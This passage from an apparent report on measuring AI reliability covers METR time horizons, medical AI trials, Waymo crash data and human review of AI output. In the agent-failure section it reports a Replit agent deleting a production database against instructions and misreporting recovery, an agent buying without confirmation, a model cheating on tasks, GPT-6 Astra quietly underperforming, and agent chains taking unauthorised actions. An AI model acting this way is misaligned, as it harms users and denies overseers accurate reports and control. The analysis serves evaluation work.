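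After the first version appeared in February 2026, four readers pointed out that its formula for outcome consistency mistakenly gave a score of zero to every task without a unanimous result. The team also discovered that agents could find GAIA's answers, in some cases by going directly to a website that hosted a copy. The published scores correct both problems. In late November 2026, the newest models on the dashboard were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so it had no scores for GPT-6 Astra or the Claude Fable models.

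### How errors add up

Small error rates add up over an agent's steps as they do over the brackets in a tray. With 99% success per step over 100 independent steps, the chance of finishing without a mistake is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so nearly two runs in three contain an error. To complete 100 steps correctly 90% of the time, the agent would need a success rate of about 99.9% per step.

This calculation is a useful warning, but it doesn't predict success rates well because steps are rarely independent and agents can correct some errors. An agent that writes faulty code, sees the test fail and fixes the fault loses only a little time. If it repairs nine errors in ten, its chance of finishing with no unrepaired errors rises from 37% to about 90%.

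Errors also cluster in particular tasks. Suppose an agent makes no errors on 90% of its tasks but gets one step in ten wrong on average on the other 10%. Its success rate per step is again 99%, but it completes about 90% of the tasks because all its errors fall in that 10%.

Other kinds of dependence make things worse. Some systems become less reliable as a session goes on. In 2023 Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot after long ones produced invented facts and hostile replies. If an agent's success rate per step drops from 99% to 98% halfway through a 100-step task, its chance of finishing without an error falls from 37% to 22%. Later steps can also build on an early mistake, leaving more to undo by the time anyone notices it.

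### Time horizons

METR measures performance on whole tasks, which avoids having to assume anything about individual steps. It first estimates how long each of its tasks takes a human expert. Most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. An agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time:

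P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the agent's *50% time horizon*. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success. Both horizons measure task difficulty by how long a human takes, not by how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

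Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
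| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% shortens the horizon by a factor of four to ten. It can also change which model looks best. Claude Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, although the estimates are uncertain enough that the order could be reversed. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 80% horizon runs from 27 minutes to nearly three hours.

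An 80% success rate is still far too low for most high-stakes work. If the fitted curve for Claude Mythos Preview held at higher success rates, the model's 99% horizon would be about three and a half minutes. METR doesn't publish such a figure, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. The curve is also doubtful in that range. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, and found that it hardly rose between two and 30 minutes. If so, the horizon for a strict success rate could lie almost anywhere in that range.

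The horizons have doubled about every four months. That trend is more certain than any single value in the table. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler redid the analysis, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

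Newer models are hard to measure. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. The estimates also depend on how cheating is counted. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) calculated a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours if runs in which the model cheated counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes, as they would if runs were judged only by whether the final check passed. METR considers none of these figures robust.

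METR's tasks are also more clearly defined than most paid work, since each has clear instructions and a result that software can score. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models kept improving quickly but remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Many high-stakes decisions are more like this work than like coding, because nobody can check the answer automatically or straight away.

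### Failures that accuracy doesn't record

In July 2025 a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to make changes. It then gave a false answer about whether the data could be recovered, as The Working Prototype's *build for reliability* recounts. An accuracy score would treat this as one failed run, the same as putting a file in the wrong folder. If the test checked only whether the agent had finished the code it was asked for, the run might count as a success. Similarly, OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation, which might count as a success if the test checked only whether the item was bought.

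Rabanser and colleagues argue that their measures could have exposed the Replit agent's weakness before release, by grading the severity of its errors and testing whether the ban on deleting data held up when reworded. That seems too confident. Five runs of each of 26 tasks make 130 runs. Even if none included a deletion, the rule of three would rule out only deletion rates above about 2.3%, and the evidence is weaker still because the runs repeat the same tasks. A test of this size would probably miss a rare failure that could still be disastrous in a product with many users.

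An agent can also do a task badly despite being able to do it well. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some tasks without saying so. Low scores on those tasks would look like a lack of ability, and scores on all other tasks would look normal. Testers can tell the difference only by comparing closely matched tasks, some with the feature that triggers the poor work and some without it. A reviewer who relies on the agent to report its doubts gets no warning. This is more troubling than an ordinary mistake because reliability estimates usually depend on the assumption that a system that did well in testing applies the same ability in use.

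Teams of agents can fail even when each member does well alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, November 2026) describes one cause, diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent checks less because another could do it. Testing the agents one at a time can't reveal this problem, because an agent tested alone has no other agent to rely on.

Pan and colleagues describe two more problems, both from recent experiments. The first is that agents built on the same model tend to fail on the same cases. If two agents each miss 10% of errors and one reviews the other's work, multiplying the rates suggests that only 1% of errors get past both. But if they miss exactly the same errors, 10% get past both, and the second agent adds expense without catching anything more. The second problem is that, in some hierarchies where agents pass work down a chain, longer chains completed more tasks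 but also took more unauthorised actions. A company that tracked only completed tasks would see an improvement and miss the rise in unauthorised actions.

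## The record in medicine, driving and weather forecasting

Some of the best evidence on how machine learning performs in use comes from medicine, driving and hurricane forecasting. In each field, researchers have counted a system's errors and compared them with those of people doing the same work.

### Breast-cancer screening

In much of Europe, two radiologists read every screening mammogram. A large Swedish trial tested whether software could take over part of this work. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported on 105,934 women randomly assigned to either the usual double reading or reading with AI. In the AI group, the software marked suspicious areas and graded each mammogram's risk, which determined whether one radiologist or two read it.

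The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and that are found before the next screening or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 cases against 93. The ratio is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers had set out to show that AI was not much worse, and the result is narrowly within the 20% increase they had decided in advance to accept. It doesn't show that AI prevents interval cancers, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12% difference as a reduction.

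Two other results are firmer. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detection didn't bring more false alarms. Earlier analyses of the trial, summarised in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), found that with AI, radiologists had 44% less reading to do and screening detected 29% more cancers.

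The gain in sensitivity is easy to over-read. The calculation divides the cancers found at screening by those cancers plus the interval cancers:

with AI: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

without AI: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared in the two years after screening. Some of the other 65 or so would probably have surfaced later. Others might never have caused symptoms, in which case those women had treatment they didn't need. Only longer follow-up can show how many there were of each kind.

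The trial is good evidence for letting such software replace the second radiologist on low-risk mammograms in a programme like Sweden's. The software never read a mammogram alone, so the trial doesn't support removing radiologists altogether. It also tested only one product. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies it as version 1.7.0 of a system called Transpara. The trial began in 2021 and reported in 2026, and such software changes every year, so a clinic that buys a later version has to either assume it is at least as good as the one tested or check.

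### Diagnosing simulated patients

Microsoft's MAI-DxO coordinates language models that question a patient, order tests and settle on a diagnosis. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, reported that it solved up to 85% of a set of published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The experienced physicians it was compared with solved 19.9%, but according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, all 21 were generalists and had no access to search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI. Doctors with a difficult case would normally look things up and call a specialist.

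A newer Microsoft study, published in *Science* in October 2026, let the physicians use reference materials. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right on 83% of the very hard journal cases, against 36% for the physicians, and on 80% of more typical emergency cases, against 47%. The physicians did much better than in 2025, perhaps partly because they could look things up. The emergency results matter more than those on rare diseases, because they show that the system's advantage isn't limited to cases a journal chose for their difficulty.

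The study still compares the system with a generalist working alone, the first doctor a patient sees. In practice the hardest cases go on to specialists, so the comparison doesn't show whether the system would match the answer a good hospital eventually reaches. The patients were also simulated. In the 2025 version, another language model had the case file, gave findings on request, and made up plausible results for tests that weren't in the file. Real patients leave things out and contradict themselves, and real tests take days and occasionally cause injury. Every journal case also ends in a definite diagnosis, so these cases can't show how often the system would diagnose a disease in someone who has none. The results are strong evidence of capability and a good reason to run a trial with real patients.

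### Missed emergencies

No doctor checks a consumer chatbot's answers before patients see them, and the worst errors concern urgency. In February 2026 Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York published a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, in *Nature Medicine*. They wrote 60 medical scenarios and varied details such as the patient's sex and race, which gave 960 answers to grade. The chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. It recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but in some scenarios it told patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes to see a doctor within a day or two. It was also more likely to underestimate the urgency of borderline cases when a friend or relative in the scenario played down the symptoms.

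OpenAI objected that people don't normally use the product this way. That is a fair point, since follow-up questions in a real conversation might bring out the decisive symptom, though they might not if the patient doesn't know what is worth mentioning. The test also applies to the service as it was in early 2026, and newer models may do better. But such failures will probably still be hard to see in an average. If 2% of health questions are emergencies, a chatbot that underrates half of them and answers everything else perfectly is still 99% accurate.

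*First, Do NOHARM*, a 2025 study by David Wu and colleagues, tested 31 language models on 100 real questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists. Experts rated how much harm each possible recommendation could do. The worst models gave potentially severely harmful advice in about 22% of cases. Roughly three quarters of the errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. Omissions are hard to notice because everything the model did write may be correct. Yet the best models did better on safety than generalist physicians who answered the same questions, so a high rate of harmful answers doesn't by itself show that patients would be safer without the model.

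### Why the setting of a study matters

Simulated cases are cheap and safe, and researchers can give the same ones to every doctor and model. They test whether a system can reach the right answer from information that somebody has already put into words. They can't measure the system's effect on patients' health, because no real patients are treated.

A randomised trial can show whether an AI system affects patients' outcomes. Chance decides which patients get the AI, so the two groups are alike except for the treatment, and a large difference in outcomes must come from the AI or from the way staff use it. The Swedish trial is therefore far stronger evidence than the MAI-DxO studies, even though its main result is much less dramatic.

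Data from routine use cover conditions that trials leave out, such as hurried staff, older equipment and patients whom a trial would exclude. In 2025 Nora Eisemann and colleagues reported on 463,094 women in Germany's breast-cancer screening programme, where radiologists could choose whether to use AI. Detection was 17.6% higher with AI, and the share of women called back for more tests didn't rise. However, the radiologists' choices could have made the two groups different in ways that statistical corrections don't fully remove. Data from routine use are therefore weaker than a trial at showing that AI caused an improvement, but better at showing whether the improvement lasts elsewhere. Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model without either kind of evidence.

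### Waymo and human drivers

Driving has far more data from ordinary use than medicine does, nearly all of it from Waymo. Other American robotaxi companies publish few or no mileage figures, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

The most useful outside comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. The main difficulty was deciding what counts as a crash. Robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact, even a scraped undercarriage, while people don't report about half of their crashes to the police. The researchers read descriptions of 736 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They counted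 the 22% rated "yes" or "maybe" as crashes, and including every "maybe" works against Waymo. Of these crashes, 64 involved a driverless Waymo car.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| With a non-fatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Hitting another vehicle from behind | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
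| Being hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Involving a pedestrian | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Involving a cyclist | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and the lower bound of the interval is a 60% reduction. The figures for pedestrians and cyclists are based on only one and three crashes respectively, so they are almost no evidence of whether Waymo is safer or more dangerous for those groups.

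Waymo's own data cover more driving, with 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark for human drivers, 93% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian, and 86% fewer that injured a cyclist. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, which is about 3 crashes compared with an expected 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%. Waymo uses the same methods as its peer-reviewed study, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, which covered 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that the largest reduction in that study was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

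### Choosing the human baseline

The two sources use different human crash rates for comparison. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71, roughly five times as high.

Much of the gap probably comes from geography. The IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and quieter places where Waymo's cars didn't go. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets its cars use most, which tend to be dense and dangerous. It also assumes that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so it raises the human rate by nearly half. Both adjustments are reasonable and make Waymo look better. In San Francisco, the IIHS figures imply 76% fewer injury crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer over a longer period. Waymo has fewer injury crashes under either baseline, but anyone who quotes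 a precise percentage should say which human drivers it uses for comparison.

Both baselines describe the average driver rather than a careful one, because nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive. Teoh and colleagues warn that a driverless car isn't "safe" just because it has a lower crash rate than human drivers.

### Objections to the driving record

Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, interviewed several researchers who doubted Waymo's figures. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, had not seen an unbiased and transparent analysis. The IIHS study, published six months later, largely addresses this concern, although it had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures and on companies' own crash reports, nearly all of them partly redacted. Liu also objected that Waymo's cars mostly drove on slower streets. Excluding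 freeways only partly solves this problem. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS data were on roads with a limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, and the study had no mileage figures by speed limit to correct for the difference.

Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out that Waymo's cars carry no passengers for about half of their mileage in California. Empty cars lower the injury rate even if the driving is no better, because they have nobody inside to injure. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are also 82% less common. This is convincing evidence that most of the reduction in injuries is not due to empty cars.

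Koopman's objection about software is harder to answer. A new version could be much worse than the one the record is based on, so he thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates. Waymo says that it tests every major update thoroughly, and that dividing its miles by version would leave too few for reliable statistics. The crash rate in the IIHS data fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, which suggests that updates didn't often make the cars worse. But a good average over several years does little to show that any one release is safe. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses, and Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, suggested that a flawed update could be the cause. Waymo wouldn't address that possibility directly.

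Cummings has also asked how much Waymo's record depends on its remote staff, whom a car can contact in ambiguous situations. In reply, Waymo cites an audit by TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, which found that its remote assistance met industry standards. Outsiders can't learn from the audit how often the staff step in, so they can treat Waymo's crash rate only as the rate for the cars and staff together. The distinction matters little to a passenger as long as the staff can respond.

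### Deaths

Waymo hasn't driven enough miles to support a claim about deaths, and the company accepts this. In their first 127 million miles, its cars were in two fatal crashes, neither of which Waymo was directly responsible for. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, calculated that this was one fatal crash per 64 million miles, worse than the American average of about one death per 80 million. But Waymo's rate was better than that of human drivers in the cities that IIHS studied, who were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles away from freeways. With only two crashes, Waymo's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 18 million miles to one in 520 million.

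At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the 271 million miles that Waymo had driven by June 2026. Waymo had been in two, and it would have needed one or none to be clearly better by the usual statistical standard. Its low rate of serious injuries is encouraging, but nonfatal injuries can't establish its death rate. Koopman expects a clear comparison at around 2 billion miles, which Waymo would reach in about nine more years at its pace in the nine months to June 2026, or sooner if its fleet keeps growing.

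### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that the staff fell behind, and cars waited in the road.

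A queue of robotaxis waiting for help from staff forms suddenly. If the staff can answer 1,000 requests an hour, most cars wait only briefly when 900 requests arrive each hour. At 1,500 requests an hour, the queue grows by 500 cars an hour, and each waiting car can block others that then need help too. According to a comment from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis.

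*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing with the state regulator, gives the city's account. Waymo's 829 cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. In 96% of these cases the car eventually drove on. In the rest, as many as 64, someone had to come and move it. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the calls, mostly on hold.

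Crash rates don't include the harm done when a stopped robotaxi delays an ambulance. That harm might appear in hospital records, but nobody would attribute it to the robotaxi. Crashes per mile also treat each car as a separate risk, whereas these cars stopped together for the same reason, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Hundreds of cars stopping at once can close a district, a far greater disruption than one human driver freezing at a dark junction. The power cut also left so many cars needing help at once that the staff who were supposed to provide it could not keep up.

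Waymo had some warning, because dispatchers had struggled to get an effective response from its hotline during an emergency in June 2025, until the mayor texted the company. After the outage Waymo gave its cars information about power cuts so that they would proceed more decisively, and it promised better emergency plans. If the cars send staff fewer requests, queues should be shorter, but staff will also check fewer junctions where the lights have failed, and Waymo will have to show that the cars don't need those checks. In Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, Koopman said, "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem." At a city hearing in March 2026, SFCTA, the county transportation authority, recorded that Waymo declined to reveal how many remote operators it has for each car. That ratio is the most useful single number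 for predicting whether the fleet would cope with an earthquake.

### Hurricane forecasts

Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center predict where a storm's centre will be and how strong its winds will be, up to five days ahead. The storm then supplies the right answers. The center measures the track error as the distance between the predicted and actual positions, and the intensity error in knots of wind speed. It also checks whether a model beats a simple statistical forecast that uses only the storm's recent behaviour and the records of past storms:

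skill = (e_simple − e_model) / e_simple

Here e is the average error. A model with zero skill is no better than the simple forecast, however sophisticated it may be.

Google DeepMind's model learns from past weather instead of calculating the physics of the atmosphere. Wallace Hogsett of the National Hurricane Center told the National Weather Service in an interview that the center tested AI tools thoroughly with its partners before using any for operational decisions. Its forecasters began using them as guidance during the 2025 season, alongside older models. According to Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center*, the center's annual review found that DeepMind's model was the season's best individual model for predicting both a storm's track and its intensity. Google DeepMind (2026) also reported that the model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models'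 two-day forecasts, which gives an extra day to evacuate a coast.

Scoring hurricane track and intensity forecasts separately turned out to be essential. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that both DeepMind's model and an AI model from the European weather centre had lower track errors in 2025 than the National Hurricane Center's official forecast, but the European model showed no skill in forecasting intensity. Someone who judged it only by its track forecasts would have wrongly trusted its intensity forecasts too, and preparing for the wrong wind speed may be as dangerous for a town as preparing for the wrong landfall.

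Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist, reported in September 2026 that DeepMind's model had again beaten the official track forecasts that season, by up to 30% at five days. It only matched them on intensity, and Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) shows that a consensus forecast, which combines several models, did better than either. This is a strong argument for keeping the older models, because their errors differ from the new one's.

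A model that learns from past storms might fail on a storm unlike any of them. James Franklin, who analyses forecast errors, told Michigan Public (2025) that developers built such models to find very subtle patterns in historical records. So far, extreme storms haven't exposed a weakness. DeepMind's model still came out ahead in the 2025 Atlantic season, when three hurricanes reached Category 5, the strongest class. But that season had only 13 named storms. The National Hurricane Center issues a new forecast every six hours, which produces hundreds of scores, but successive forecasts for one storm tend to be right or wrong together. Two good seasons are therefore a test on a few dozen storms, not hundreds of independent trials. The risk is tolerable because forecasters compare the model with others and decide on the official forecast and any warnings themselves.

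### What the successes have in common

| | Mammography software | Waymo's cars | DeepMind's hurricane model | Consumer health chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Grade one kind of image | Drive in chosen cities | Predict a storm's track and strength | Answer any health question |
| When errors come to light | Within about two years | At once, for crashes | Within five days | Often never |
| Baseline | Two radiologists | Local drivers | Official forecasts and other models | Seldom measured |
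| Fallback | A radiologist reads every image | Stop and ask remote staff | Forecasters and other models | The user's own judgement |

The three successful systems each have a task narrow enough to test, and someone has measured how well people or older methods do it. A narrow task isn't enough. Epic's sepsis model had one too, but there was no clear measure of its errors because its scores partly reflected what doctors already suspected.

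Fast feedback helps most when the system changes often. The hurricane center can find out within one season that a model has got worse, and a robotaxi company can detect a rise in minor crashes within months. Feedback on mammography is slower, so the Swedish researchers ran a large trial with years of follow-up. A chatbot's developer rarely learns what happened to a patient whom the chatbot advised to delay seeking care. The developer can collect complaints and run tests, but neither shows how often the advice was wrong.

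The fallbacks differ more than the table suggests. A radiologist who reads every mammogram doesn't depend on the software to ask for help, and a forecaster always has other models on the screen. Waymo's remote staff mostly wait for the cars to call them, and the outage showed that one event can cause too many calls at once. This kind of fallback needs testing under conditions that would make every car call together, because its performance on an ordinary day is very little evidence that it can handle that load.

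These features also make a system's reliability easier to measure, which partly explains why some fields have better evidence than others. For a chatbot that answers any health question, the figures are missing, so its reliability in ordinary use is unknown, which is different from having been measured and found too low.

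## Whether a human check makes up for an unreliable system

Organisations that don't trust a system to act alone usually propose that a person confirm each consequential output before it takes effect. For this to work, the person has to notice when an output is wrong, have enough time and information to look into it, be willing to overrule the system, and stay skilled at a task that the system now mostly does. Experiments have tested all these conditions, and people often fail to meet them.

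### People and machines deciding together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They put the different tasks on one scale with Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores

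Combinations of people and AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two, person or AI. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, those differences would be 6.4 and 2.3 points.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, combining them with the AI gave better results than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One of the included studies shows both patterns. Its AI systems were 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People judged 55% of the reviews correctly alone and 69% with the AI's advice, so they would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave. They identified 81% of the birds correctly alone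 and 90% with advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

A human check therefore helps most when the reviewers are more accurate than the system. But organisations often adopt a system because it outperforms their staff, and rely on those same staff to correct its errors.

An update covers generative AI, which produces text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read the studies, and had covered 420 papers by October 2026. The pattern was the same: people working with AI scored 0.53 better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone. Both analyses measure average performance, so they can't show whether human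 checks stop the few most dangerous errors. A hospital might reasonably accept slightly lower average accuracy in exchange for a check that did.

### Noticing that the advice is wrong

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

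The doctors who received some wrong advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free advice, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the correct recommendations helped both groups equally, the gap on cases with wrong advice was about 28 points. The advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the doctors consulted it.

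The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap comes from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. An older experiment separates the two. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians were right 73% of the time by themselves, 61.7% with a deliberately biased model, and 63.9% when that model also explained its predictions, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The explanations made no statistically significant difference. Bad advice can therefore make clinicians less accurate than they would be with no advice.

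Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In another 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists ten mammograms with correct AI suggestions, then 40 more, 12 of which had wrong suggestions. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

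A more recent trial had a much better result. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without a model's help. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and the researchers found that it misled a pathologist into adopting its wrong answer in only 12 of those 120.

So the diagnosis became less accurate with the model than without it. The pathologist may have been wrong anyway in some of the other 108, but most of these specialists evidently didn't just copy the model. They could examine the tissue themselves, whereas the doctors in Pakistan had a short written case and a fluent argument for the wrong diagnosis.

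### Why rare errors are the hardest to catch

In most of these experiments, the advice was wrong far more often than a good system's would be. A doctor who spots one planted error has reason to suspect the next recommendation. By contrast, if a system makes one error in 1,000 outputs, a reviewer who checks 100 a day sees an error only about once every two working weeks.

People search less well for things they seldom find. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. A reviewer of a very accurate AI system also seldom finds errors, and so has the same reason to stop looking early. The figures don't apply directly, though, because checking a system's reasoning is a different task from searching a picture.

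Suppose the reviewer catches half of the errors. Let e be the system's error rate, d the share of errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Then

final error rate = e × (1 − d) + (1 − e) × f

With e = 0.001, d = 0.5 and f = 0, the final error rate is 0.0005, or one in 2,000. Of the 100 errors in 100,000 outputs, the reviewer misses 50. The reviewer reads 2,000 outputs for each error caught, which takes about 33 hours at one minute per output. The reviewer would have to catch 99% of the errors to reduce the final rate to one in 100,000.

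This assumes that the reviewer never changes a correct output to a wrong one. If the reviewer does so for one correct output in 1,000, that adds about 100 new errors to the 50 missed ones, and the final error rate is 50% higher than with no review. The check reduces errors only if the reviewer wrongly changes fewer than about one correct output in 2,000. Few people are that accurate at anything difficult, which helps to explain why adding a person to an AI system that outperforms them so often lowers accuracy.

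### Time, information and willingness to overrule

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested pathologists under time pressure. They estimated what share of the cells in a sample were tumour cells, first by themselves and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they followed the AI's advice and moved their estimate across a 25% threshold. This corrected 29 mistakes and overturned 38 correct judgements. Those 38 were about 7% of all assessments, but the rate must be higher among assessments with wrong advice, since the 560 include cases where the advice was right. Time pressure didn't change how often pathologists gave up a correct judgement, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse.

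Members of the public often lack the information to check a system's answer. Andrew Bean and colleagues gave nearly 1,300 people medical scenarios and asked them what the condition might be and where to seek care. Reuters (2026) reports that the ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to a bleed on the brain. On their own, the three chatbots tested identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who relied on a search engine or their own judgement.

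The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that participants often didn't know which details the chatbot needed, and couldn't tell the good suggestions in its replies from the bad ones. The chatbots included GPT-4o, which is now old, and newer models may be better at asking for missing details. That would help less with judging the replies, because a person with no medical training still has little basis for rejecting a plausible diagnosis.

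Overruling a system helps only if people do it in the right cases. In a 2024 trial with 50 doctors, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts that GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it evidently made little use of its better answers. American judges also often overrule risk-scoring tools. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites evidence from several jurisdictions that judges frequently detain defendants whom the tool recommended releasing, and that they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

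### Staying skilled

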